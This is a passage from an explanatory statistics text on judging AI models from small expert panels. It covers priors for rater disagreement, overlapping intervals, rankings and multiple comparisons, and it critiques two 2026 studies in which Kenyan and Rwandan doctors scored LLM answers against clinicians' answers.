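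The t interval assumes that the experts' differences are roughly normal. Suppose that 90% of a profession prefer model A by 0.3 points, with almost no disagreement among them, while the other 10% prefer B by 0.7. The true average is then 0.2 points in favor of A. A random panel of four has a 66% chance of including nobody from the minority, in which case the interval would be very narrow, centered around 0.3, and would miss the true average. A Bayesian analysis that assumes normality has the same weakness, though a prior that makes very small values of σ improbable would widen the interval.

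A mixed model can also allow for new questions and for gaps in the table. Many programs still multiply its standard error by 1.96, which repeats the mistake of treating the variation among raters as known. Small-sample corrections, such as the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods, use a t multiplier with an estimated number of degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of four raters and 50 items, the standard error was 0.161, and multiplying it by 1.96 gave an interval from −0.07 to 0.57. Satterthwaite's formula gives about 5.6 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.49, so the interval becomes −0.15 to 0.65. Four raters alone would give three degrees of freedom, but the number is higher here because part of the uncertainty comes from the 50 items.

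Qiu mentions similar corrections for clustered data. They improve coverage but still rely entirely on the clusters in the sample. A Bayesian model is most useful where these methods fall short, for instance when ordinal scores have many gaps or when there is good outside evidence about how much experts differ.

### Choosing a prior for how much experts differ

The 1/σ prior works in the four-expert calculation because each expert contributes a single number. It fails in a full model with separate terms for raters and items. The raters' scores then contain other noise, so the data never rule out σ = 0, meaning no real disagreement among raters. Since the area under 1/σ near zero is infinite, the posterior's total is also infinite and the posterior cannot be used.

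The statistician Andrew Gelman gave influential advice on this problem in 2006, in a paper on priors for variance parameters in hierarchical models. Analysts had often used a supposedly neutral inverse-gamma prior for the variance, with two very small constants. Gelman showed that the result could depend heavily on those constants when the groups differed little. He recommended a flat prior on the standard deviation when there are enough groups, and a *half-t* prior when there are few. A half-t distribution is the part of a t distribution above zero. The version with one degree of freedom, the half-Cauchy, has a density proportional to

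1 / (1 + σ²/A²)

The half-Cauchy prior is nearly flat for values of σ well below its scale A and falls steadily above it. Gelman's example was school programmes that coached students for an admissions test. A flat prior gave sensible results with eight schools, but with only three it left a large probability on absurdly big differences between schools. A half-Cauchy prior with A set slightly higher than the differences anyone would expect removed most of that probability.

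For the four experts, the half-Cauchy prior gives these intervals:

| Scale A | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 to 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.16 to 0.66 |

A prior scale of 0.5 would suit ratings from 1 to 5 if the analyst expects most experts' gaps to fall within half a point of the average but wants to allow for larger differences. Quadrupling the scale widens the interval by only about a third, so the exact scale matters less than avoiding a prior that puts serious weight on impossible values.

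Earlier panels can provide a more informative prior. Suppose three panels of five experts have compared similar models on the same scale, and that the standard deviation of the experts' gaps within those panels was 0.25. Each panel contributes four degrees of freedom, making 12 in all. If the new experts differ as much as the earlier ones did, the combined variance is

(12 × 0.25² + 0.13) / (12 + 3) = 0.0587

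The standard error is √(0.0587/4), or 0.121. The multiplier for 15 degrees of freedom is 2.131, so the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.51. A frequentist who pooled the variances would get the same numbers. If the earlier standard deviation had been 0.4, the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.64.

Earlier panels are useful only to the extent that they resemble the new one. Pharmacists' disagreement about drug doses is little help in estimating psychologists' disagreement about empathy. An analyst who doubts the match can count the earlier panels as fewer degrees of freedom. Qiu's results justify some caution even when the match is close. Among AI systems attempting the same tasks, the share of variation between software projects ranged from under 1% to about 7%. The larger obstacle is that few studies publish the difference each expert found between the models, and analysts can't use a panel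 this way without those figures.

### When the prior decides the answer

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how much a prior can matter when the data don't settle a question. Morandi and Viswanathan took AI answers that GPT-4 had scored and counted those with at least 7 out of 10 as good, which was 62% of them. They then simulated users who could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, so only 26% of the feedback was positive.

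The task was to recover the 62% from the feedback alone. Four of the Bayesian models sorted the answers into 18 topics:

| Bayesian model | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the link between satisfaction and responding | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| One pair of response rates for all topics | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Separate response rates per topic, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
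| Separate response rates per topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Only the last interval contains the true value. In 50 repetitions of the simulation, the first model's intervals missed it every time and were typically 6 percentage points wide. The last model's intervals contained it every time but were typically 40 points wide.

The weak priors failed because the model has three unknowns per topic (the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and that of dissatisfied users), but each topic provides only two numbers, the count of responses and the count of positive ones. Many combinations of the unknowns fit equally well, and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Under the informed priors, satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The prior on the share of good answers was uninformative.

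The 50 successes are less impressive than they look. Correct 95% intervals would miss two or three times in 50 on average, though they would have an 8% chance of never missing. The intervals extended 20 points either side, almost four times the typical error of about 5 points. If errors were normal, well-calibrated intervals would extend only 2.9 times the typical error, so these were probably somewhat too wide. The informed prior was also close to the truth by design, because the simulated response rates for satisfied users averaged exactly 7%. In a fairer test, Morandi and Viswanathan tried four strengths of bias, from none to a maximum ratio of 30 to 1. The informed model's interval still contained the truth each time, with errors of 4 to 13 points.

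Standard checks would not have identified the worst model, because its sampling had converged and it predicted new feedback almost as well as the best model. A panel's data provide some information about how much raters differ, so the prior has less influence there than in this study. But a rating model without a rater slope can be overconfident in the same way as the model in the first row of the table.

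### Reporting how much the prior matters

An evaluator with a small panel should publish the difference between the models in each expert's ratings, the prior for σ, and the reason for choosing that prior. The evaluator should also give the interval under at least two other reasonable priors, for example with the prior's scale halved and doubled, and the plain t interval where the design allows one. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

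For the four experts, all three half-Cauchy intervals and the t interval include zero, and their upper ends range from 0.55 to 0.66. An evaluator can therefore safely report that A might be about half a point better and that a small advantage for B remains possible. The prior from earlier panels needs more care because a standard deviation of 0.25 from those panels gives an interval that just includes zero, while 0.20 would give 0.04 to 0.46. If the evaluator published only the second interval, the result would depend on a difference of 0.05 in a number estimated from other people's ratings.

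## When do the ratings show that one model is better than another?

The four experts' interval was for the difference between two models. Many evaluations instead give a separate interval for each model, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. This check misses real differences, especially when the same experts rated both models.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose model A has a mean rating of 4.5 and model B a mean of 4.2, each with a standard error of 0.12. Their 95% intervals run from 4.26 to 4.74 and from 3.96 to 4.44, so they overlap. To find out whether A is better, the analyst needs an interval for the *contrast*, the estimated difference between the two models. Its standard error is

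SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)]

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in the two means. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 0.170 and the interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.63. If they correlate at 0.6, the standard error is 0.107 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.51. The two published intervals are the same in both cases, but only the second case gives clear evidence that A is better.

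When the same experts rate both models on the same items, the errors in the two mean ratings are correlated, because a strict rater or a hard question lowers both means. Readers cannot work out this correlation from two separate intervals, so the evaluator has to publish an interval for the difference between the models.

Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the means are 3.92 standard errors apart. The 95% interval for the difference between the means excludes zero at 2.77 standard errors if the errors are independent, and at 1.75 if they correlate at 0.6. In a typical set of 10,000 simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, although a test at the 5% level should be non-significant only 95% of the time when there is no true difference. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to matching such a test, but they suit independent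 samples. With a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator would have to draw 62% intervals.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives two rules for comparing 95% intervals. If the intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. If one interval contains the other's point estimate, the difference is not significant. The first rule holds for any correlation, but the second can fail when raters are shared. For example, if B's mean were 4.28, it would lie inside A's interval, but with a correlation of 0.6 the interval for the difference would run from 0.01 to 0.43, which excludes zero. Misreading is still common, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes ecologists who often take overlap to mean that two populations do not differ.

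### Better by how much?

A Bayesian analysis gives a posterior distribution for the contrast. The share of that distribution above zero is the *probability of superiority*, the probability that A's true mean rating is higher than B's. (Some authors use the same name for the chance that one answer from A outscores one from B, which measures the size of the advantage instead.) With a flat prior, the probability of superiority in the example is 0.96 if the errors are independent and 0.997 if they correlate at 0.6.

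These probabilities are closely related to p-values. Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, showed that the one-sided p-value is equivalent to the posterior probability that the effect is not in the claimed direction. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) derives the same result for a normal prior as the prior becomes infinitely broad. A 95% probability of superiority under a flat prior therefore corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05, or a two-sided one of 0.10. This is a lower standard than requiring a 95% interval to exclude zero, which takes a probability of 97.5%. With independent errors, an evaluator could truthfully report both a 96% probability that A is better and an interval that includes zero.

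The evaluator has to choose a margin to judge whether the advantage matters, preferably before seeing the ratings, because neither figure shows this. If clinicians would not care about a difference of less than 0.2 points, the *region of practical equivalence* runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The posterior gives the probability that the difference lies inside, above or below this region. The table adds two invented comparisons to the example and assumes normal posteriors.

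| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | A better at all | A better by over 0.2 | Within 0.2 | B better by over 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.09 to 0.51 | over 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.18 | under 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.170 | −0.03 to 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.28 | under 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.030 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.95 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.250 | −0.44 to 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

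A difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03 gives a 95% probability that A is better, but the advantage is almost certainly too small to matter. Small panels rarely achieve this precision when raters are treated as random. When raters are treated as fixed, four people scoring about 580 items would be enough, given the standard deviations from the earlier planning example. Studies are therefore most likely to find a high probability of a trivial difference when they use many items and don't account for variation among raters.

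When the standard error is 0.25, the same difference of 0.05 leaves a 43% probability that one model or the other is better by more than 0.2 points. The panel has therefore not shown that the models are equal, although this result would usually be reported as "no clear difference". The guide to misreadings gives a related example of two trials that both found a difference of 3. Their results agreed perfectly, but the p-values were 0.13 and 0.003 because the standard errors were 2 and 1.

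*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) reports a comparison of two language systems in which one was more accurate by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 5.7. Under a flat prior and a normal approximation, the probability that this system is better is 0.999. The probability that it is better by at least 2 points is 0.91, falling to 0.67 for at least 3 points and 0.09 for at least 5. The 0.09 is the relevant probability for a buyer who needs a 5-point improvement to justify the cost of switching.

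The psychologist John Kruschke has promoted a decision rule based on the region of practical equivalence. Two models count as equivalent if the 95% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the region, and as different if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the result is undecided. In the table, only the comparison with a standard error of 0.03 meets either condition, and its models count as equivalent. The rule leaves the interval from 0.09 to 0.51 undecided because, although A is very probably better, its advantage might be too small to matter.

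It is very hard for a small panel to show that two models are equivalent. If the difference between the models' ratings varies across experts with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as in the planning example, four experts can't get the standard error below 0.125. Even if they found no average difference, the 95% interval would extend about 0.25 either side of zero, beyond the equivalence margin of 0.2. With a t multiplier, at least nine experts would be needed to fit the interval within that margin.

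### Which model is best?

When there are more than two models, readers usually want a ranking. The analyst can rank the models in each posterior draw and calculate the share of draws in which each one comes first, second and so on. These shares are the *rank probabilities*.

Suppose model A has a mean rating of 4.5 and four rivals each have 4.4, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.12 for each mean. A has a 72% probability of being better than any given rival, but only a 44% probability of being the best of the five. Each rival has a 14% probability of being the best. A league table would put A first, and A is the most sensible choice if nothing else separates the models, but there is a 56% probability that at least one rival is better.

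Rank probabilities do not show the size of the gaps between models, so a model can be almost certain to rank first by a margin too small to notice. Uncertainty about a model's mean can also raise its chances of ranking first and of ranking last. If five models all have a mean of 4.4, but one has a standard error of 0.30 and the others 0.05, the uncertain model has about a 43% probability of being best and the same probability of being worst. Reporting only the probability of being best would make the least-tested model look like the leader. Rank probabilities are therefore most useful alongside the contrasts between models.

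### A rule for declaring ties

To avoid ranking models on noise, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) advise in *Don't Pass@k* against declaring a winner when two models' credible intervals overlap, but they use a less strict rule in their own rankings. They order the models by posterior mean, divide the difference between each pair of neighbors by its standard error, and give both models the same rank if the result, z, is below 1.645. A z of 1.645 corresponds to a 95% probability that the order is right.

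These two rules, and two based on the contrast, do not agree about the means of 4.5 and 4.2.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% intervals must not overlap | Tie |
| z of at least 1.645, errors independent | A ranks higher (z = 1.77) |
| 95% interval for the contrast excludes zero, errors independent | No clear difference |
| 95% interval for the contrast excludes zero, errors correlate at 0.6 | A is better |

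Hariri and colleagues tested their ranking rule on eleven simulated models with known success rates, each of which attempted 30 questions 80 times. A ranking by averages alone put a model with a true success rate of 60.8% above one with 62.1%, and it separated two models that were equal. Their rule ranked both pairs as ties. It also tied some models that the simple ranking had placed in the right order, such as two with true rates of 54.2% and 52.8%. It gave the eleven models seven ranks, although there were ten different true success rates. The differences it missed were small in this case, all under 1.5 percentage points.

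Detecting such small differences takes many more attempts. For the models at 60.8% and 62.1%, z would reach 1.645 only after about 199 attempts per question, and 1.96 after about 285. An evaluator who followed the advice about overlap literally and waited for two non-overlapping 95% intervals would need roughly 570, twice as many as a direct 95% interval for the contrast requires. Non-overlap needs a z of about 1.41 times 1.96, and the number of attempts grows with the square of z.

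On real mathematics tests, the rule sorted 20 models into 11 to 14 different ranks, depending on the test. It can also give models the same rank through a chain of ties. If three models have means of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1, and each difference has a standard error of 0.17, both pairs of neighbors tie. All three models then get the same rank, even though the first and third differ by 0.4 points (z = 2.4). Comparing every pair directly would reveal this difference.

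The uncertainty in these rankings comes from repeated attempts at a fixed set of questions. Different models' attempts are independent, so Hariri and colleagues are right to combine the errors as if ρ were zero. Their method can also handle scores with several levels, including experts' ratings, but they note that it does not resolve disagreement or bias in the scoring. If the same panel rated every model, an analyst would also have to account for the variation among raters and the correlation between models.

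### Does Bayesian analysis remove the multiple-comparisons problem?

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely one is to look convincing by chance. Some researchers believe Bayesian methods avoid this problem, and Mwaniki and colleagues rely on that belief in their Kenyan study. *Practical Bayesian Inference in Neuroscience* gives the usual argument that the posterior stays the same no matter how many comparisons the analyst makes.

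If the true effects follow the prior, a contrast with a 97% probability of being positive will be positive 97% of the time, even if the analyst picked it as the most striking of a hundred. But a broad prior is usually wrong about the size of the effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, a prior with a standard deviation of 10 points gives high probability to enormous gaps between models. When most of the true gaps are small, much of the size of the largest observed gaps is due to chance, and the broad prior does not correct for this.

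Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, base their argument on partial pooling, not on Bayesian analysis as such. The more similar the effects seem, the more strongly their statistical model pulls the estimates together. The z of a contrast becomes

z(pooled) = z(separate) / √(1 + s²/σ²)

where s is the standard error of each effect and σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, which the analyst estimates from the data. Pooling shrinks the difference faster than it shrinks the uncertainty, so z always falls.

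The next table applies the formula to two models whose mean ratings have an observed difference of 0.42 points. Each mean has a standard error of 0.12, and the errors are independent, so z is 2.5 without pooling.

| Standard deviation of true model effects | Pooled difference | z | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (broad prior) | 0.42 | 2.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
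| 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.87 |

Gelman and colleagues tested pooling in simulations based on eight schools that coached students for an admissions test. The true effects differed only slightly, with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Separate estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 5% for the pooled model. Only 63% of the significant differences from separate estimates had the right sign, compared with 89% of those from the pooled model. But the pooled model also found fewer differences: 0.5% of all comparisons were significant, compared with 7% for separate estimates. When the true effects varied twice as much, these figures rose to 3% and 12%.

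Pooling is sometimes less cautious than a standard correction for multiple comparisons. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores across US states, which differ substantially, their pooled model found more clear differences than the correction did.

*The dark side of the force* (Efthimiou and White, 2019) explains how Bayesian analyses without this kind of pooling can exaggerate differences. It studies network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments and usually gives each treatment's effect its own flat prior. If 19 treatments are each compared with a reference and all are equally effective, there is a 62% chance that at least one will appear significantly different. Even without significance tests, the estimate for the treatment that comes out best will tend to be exaggerated. The same applies to a ranking of AI models. If five equally good models each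 have a standard error of 0.12, the highest mean will on average be 0.28 points above the lowest.

### Five models and eleven criteria

Suppose an evaluation compares five equally good models on eleven criteria. The five models form ten pairs, so the evaluation produces 110 contrasts. With a separate flat prior for each effect, the 95% credible intervals have the same limits as ordinary confidence intervals, and on average 5.5 of the 110 will exclude zero by chance. If the evaluator highlights every contrast with a probability of superiority above 95% in either direction, an average of 11 will be highlighted by chance.

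The chance of at least one false finding depends on how closely the criteria are related. For a single criterion it is 29%, assuming independent errors in the five means. Across all eleven criteria, it would rise to 97.5% if the errors for different criteria were also independent, but stay at 29% if every criterion measured the same thing in the same way. For real criteria such as accuracy, safety and communication, the chance is probably between these two figures, because an expert who dislikes a model's answer may mark it down on all of them.

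A hierarchical rating model may not protect against false positives across many comparisons. Random intercepts for raters and items pool the estimates of rater severity and item difficulty, but not the differences between AI models. If each AI model has its own coefficient with a broad prior, and the analyst fits each criterion separately, nothing pulls the 110 contrasts towards zero. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, attribute the Bayesian adjustment to a prior link between the effects, which lets evidence about one effect change the conclusion about another. That link is missing when the priors are independent and the data are separate.

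An analyst can create the link by writing the effect of each AI model on each criterion as

overall effect of the model + the model's deviation on that criterion

and estimating one standard deviation for the overall effects and another for the deviations. A model that scores well on ten criteria would then get some credit on the eleventh, while an isolated high score would shrink. Gelman and colleagues used a similar structure for a child-health programme with eight sites and eight cognitive tests. They warn against treating every combination in a complicated design as interchangeable. If one of the five AI models is an older version that the analyst expects to do worse, the statistical model should include that information, or it may pull the older version's score too far towards the others.

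Five models also provide little information about how much models vary, so the prior for that standard deviation matters, as it does with four raters. Pooling cannot correct a standard error that leaves out disagreement among raters. If s is too small, the formula shrinks the estimates too little, and a preference shared by a few experts could still look like a difference between models.

The main alternative is to require stronger evidence for each contrast. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 110 contrasts with a standard error of 0.17, the smallest significant difference would rise from 0.33 to about 0.60 points, and the analysis would miss many real differences. Sjölander and Vansteelandt also object that frequentist theory doesn't determine which tests to count, so adding unrelated secondary analyses could overturn a strong main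 result. *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* replies that the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis and on how harmful false positives and missed effects would be.

The reply is more useful to an evaluator on this point. A hospital choosing between two models on safety has one main contrast, which it can name before anyone sees the ratings. It does not need to correct that contrast because the same experts also scored communication. A researcher who searches all 110 contrasts for a headline result should pool the estimates or correct for multiple comparisons, and should publish all 110.

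## What did two six-doctor panels in Kenya and Rwanda report?

In each of two studies published in 2026, six local doctors scored answers that five AI models and a group of local clinicians had given to front-line health workers' questions. The two rubrics had eleven very similar criteria. Mwaniki and colleagues analyzed the Kenyan scores with a Bayesian ordinal model. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, analyzed the Rwandan scores with ranks and P values. Six researchers co-wrote both papers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform.

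| | Kenya | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 507 | 524 sampled, 506 kept |
| Authors of the human answers | 51 doctors, most with under a year's experience | 14 general practitioners and 6 senior nurses |
| Raters | Six family physicians, scoring in pairs | Two groups of three senior doctors, with two scoring and one supervising |
| Scores more than one point apart | Consensus meeting, then a third physician's decision | Discussion, then removal of the question if it failed |
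| Scores one point apart | Lower score kept | Both scores kept |
| Analysis | Bayesian ordinal logistic regression | Analysis of variance on aligned ranks |

### The Kenyan scores

Kenyan nurses wrote the case *vignettes*. Doctors answered them by hand in a workshop, usually taking 10 to 15 minutes over each. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and o3. Before drawing the sample, the researchers discarded 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers, and later excluded another 15 that did not fit the nurses' questions. The article mentions no such filter for the models, so these exclusions probably raised the clinicians' average.

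The physicians did not know who had written each answer. A higher score is better on every criterion, so a high score for omissions means the answer left out little important information.

| Criterion | Clinicians | Lowest to highest model | Lowest model minus clinicians | Spread among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25 to 4.73 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
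| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30 to 4.73 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Understanding the question | 2.99 | 4.32 to 4.74 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| Severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 | 1.13 | 0.39 |
| Likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65 to 4.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
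| Demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91 to 4.94 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On each of the first eight criteria, the lowest-scoring model outscored the clinicians by at least about three times the spread in the models' scores. On the eleventh criterion, attention to local conditions, clinicians averaged 4.33 and o3 averaged 4.86.

The regression estimated the probability that an answer would score 4 or 5. For clinicians, this probability was 11% on omissions and below 50% on several other criteria, including guidelines, knowledge and severity of harm. All five models were above 90% on every criterion according to the article's results section, but on "most domains" according to its abstract. The models' credible intervals overlapped.

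These probabilities describe the final score from a pair of physicians, not each physician's own score. If one gave a 4 and the other a 3, the final score was 3. Suppose each physician would give a 4 or 5 to 95% of a model's answers and 33% of the clinicians'. If the two scored independently and the lower score was always used, 90% of the model's answers and 11% of the clinicians' would get a final score of 4 or 5. Using the lower score would by itself widen the gap from 62 to 79 percentage points.

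The rule's effect on the mean scores is easier to bound. Keeping the lower of two neighbouring scores gives a result half a point below their average, so apart from answers that went to discussion, the rule can explain at most 0.5 points of any difference. The lowest-scoring model's lead of 1.58 on omissions would still be more than a point, but the rule could in principle account for most of the 0.52 spread among the models.

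Agreement between the paired physicians was low. Mwaniki and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa for each criterion and each source of answers. The values ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers, from −0.10 to 0.31 for Gemini's, and from 0.01 to 0.40 for the other four models'. The values are low partly because the models' scores bunch near the top of the scale.

Low kappas do not undermine the gap between models and clinicians, because each kappa covers only one source of answers. On omissions, clinicians averaged 2.58 (SD 0.87) and o3 averaged 4.68 (SD 0.51). Even if two physicians agreed no better than chance about individual answers within each source, their kappa for both sources combined would be about 0.68, because both would still score o3 much higher. For two models whose means differed by only 0.1 points and whose standard deviations matched o3's, the combined kappa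 would be about 0.01.

### What the Kenyan intervals cover

The Kenyan article describes a random intercept for panel and a separate effect for each source of answers on each criterion. It mentions no terms for individual physicians, vignettes or the doctors who wrote the answers. The guide to Mwaniki and colleagues' public code also uses panel as its example of a random effect.

The article does not give the number of panels. Six physicians in fixed pairs would make three panels, but a "third panel member" settled the remaining disputes, which suggests two panels of three, as in Rwanda. Either number is too small to estimate how much panels vary.

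If the model has a panel intercept but no random slope, the interval for the difference between two sources applies to these six physicians scoring similar vignettes, not to Kenyan family physicians in general.

Leaving out the vignettes probably makes the interval for a difference too wide, because it ignores the correlation between sources that answered the same cases.

The clinicians' answers were also clustered, because each doctor wrote many of them. If the 51 doctors contributed about ten rated answers each, and a fifth of the variation in scores lay between doctors, the formula that Qiu applied to maths problems from shared templates would widen the clinicians' interval by about 65%. On omissions, it would grow from ±0.08 to ±0.13 points. The true increase could be larger because the doctors worked in teams, but it would have to be far larger to matter against a lead of 1.58 points.

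The mean scores point to a difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, although Mwaniki and colleagues interpret the overlapping intervals as a sign that all five models performed similarly. On omissions, an interval based only on the variation among vignettes runs from about 4.64 to 4.72 for o3. The lowest model averaged 4.16, and its interval would reach only 4.24 even with a standard deviation of 0.9.

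The panel intercept may explain why the published intervals still overlap. Two or three panels are too few to estimate precisely how strictly a typical panel scores. This uncertainty widens the interval for every source's probability of a 4 or 5 but largely cancels in the differences between sources. The article also says the intervals for pairwise differences overlap, which does not show whether they include zero. For these six physicians, o3 very probably did better on omissions than the lowest-scoring model.

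### The Rwandan scores

In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, and general practitioners and senior nurses answered them. The five models evaluated were Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. The doctors evaluated 416 questions and their answers in English and another 108 in Kinyarwanda.

| Model | Mean score in English | Standard deviation |
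|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2 | 4.56 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 | 1.06 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 | 0.86 |

Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points across the eleven criteria, with leads on single criteria ranging from 0.38 to 1.10. Rutunda and colleagues report a P value below 0.001 for every model's advantage over the clinicians. Meditron produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English but still outscored the clinicians.

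In each group, two doctors independently scored the six answers to each question, then discussed any scores more than a point apart. If they could not resolve the difference, the researchers removed the question. They removed 15 questions in English and 3 in Kinyarwanda. This procedure partly explains why the remaining scores agree closely.

Removing 18 questions could not have created the gap between Gemini-2 and the general practitioners. Even if general practitioners had answered half of the 506 remaining questions and all 18 removed ones, and had beaten Gemini-2 by the maximum four points on each removed question, Gemini-2 would still have led by about 0.5 points. Its lead over GPT-4o was 0.01 points across both languages and could easily have disappeared if the removed questions had been included.

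Rutunda and colleagues tested the differences with an *aligned rank transform*. To test one factor, such as the source of the answer, this method subtracts the estimated effects of the other factors from each score, ranks the adjusted scores and runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks. The factors were the criterion, the source of the answer and the language of evaluation, and the analysis included all their interactions. They describe no term for the question, the individual doctor or the group of doctors.

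If the analysis used every score, it treated about 64,000 scores as independent, although they came from 506 questions and four scoring doctors. In that case, its P values show that random scatter among individual scores is a poor explanation for the gap, but not how much the gap would vary with other questions or doctors.

The method's control of false positives is also disputed. Rutunda and colleagues state that it works even with skewed or ordinal scores. But Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, simulated ordinal data and found too many false positives when the same participants supplied scores under every condition, even on scales with equal steps, particularly those with only five or seven levels. The Rwandan doctors likewise scored every source of answers, on a five-point scale. In the simulations, an interaction between two factors could also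 make the method detect a nonexistent main effect when the data were skewed. Randomly removing a tenth of the observations raised the error rate further.

The original method can give wrong results for comparisons between pairs of models. *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (2021) proposes a corrected version. The Rwandan article does not specify whether its pairwise tests used the corrected version.

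These objections matter little for a difference of 0.83 points. Suppose general practitioners wrote 200 of the English answers and those answers' scores had a standard deviation of 1. On a single criterion, variation between questions alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.08, so 0.83 would be more than ten standard errors from zero. The objections matter more for small differences between models.

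### The gap and the ranking

Neither analysis allows for panels that disagree about the size of a gap. The table shows how much disagreement each result could withstand, using the same method as the earlier table for the rheumatology and counselling studies. It assumes two panels in each country and ignores the much smaller uncertainty from the questions.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard deviation among panels at which the interval reaches zero |
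|---|---|---|
| Kenya: lowest model over clinicians, omissions | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Kenya: lowest model over clinicians, likelihood of harm | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Rwanda: Gemini-2 over general practitioners, all criteria | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Kenya: highest model over lowest, omissions | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Rwanda: Gemini-2 over DeepSeek R1, in English | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Kenya: highest model over lowest, clarity | 0.15 | 0.11 |
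| Rwanda: Gemini-2 over GPT-4o, in English | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The last column treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from two panels would require a t multiplier of 12.7, and even the lead of 1.58 would then be uncertain if the two panels' estimates of that lead differed by more than 0.25 points. Two panels provide little evidence by themselves, so the conclusion depends partly on outside judgement about how much doctors are likely to differ.

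That judgement is fairly easy for the largest gap. With a standard deviation of 1.14, about one panel in six would find a lead below 0.44 points, and about one in six a lead above 2.72. Such wide disagreement is hard to believe among physicians who had trained together on the same rubric. The Rwandan doctors also rated the models' answers well above those of a different group of clinicians. The finding that doctors like these score the models' answers higher than the clinicians' is therefore secure.

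The ranking of the models is much less certain. The differences among the top three in Rwanda are too small to put them in order. The larger deficits of DeepSeek R1 and Meditron are probably real for these doctors, but another panel with moderately different preferences could change them. DeepSeek R1, which was in both studies, was clearly behind the leaders in Rwanda, while the Kenyan article groups it with models of broadly similar performance. These results do not contradict each other, because the questions and instructions differed, but neither supports a general ranking.

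In Kenya, o3 had the highest mean on nearly every criterion, which is stronger evidence than a narrow lead on one. But the same physicians scored the same answers on all eleven criteria, so the scores are not independent evidence. The article gives o3 the highest mean for local conditions, but lists it among the three criteria on which o3 did not tend to lead in pairwise comparisons. Six sources and eleven criteria produce 165 pairwise comparisons, and broad priors do not protect against chance findings.

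Both teams published their ratings, so an analyst could calculate the gap between two models in each panel's or doctor's ratings. That would replace much of this guesswork about disagreement with evidence.

### Long answers and different instructions

The most serious objection to the gap between models and clinicians is that the physicians were comparing answers of very different lengths. In Kenya, the clinicians' answers had a median length of 100 words, and half were between 72 and 133 words. The models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A longer answer can include more diagnoses, treatments and warnings, so it is less likely to lose points for omissions.

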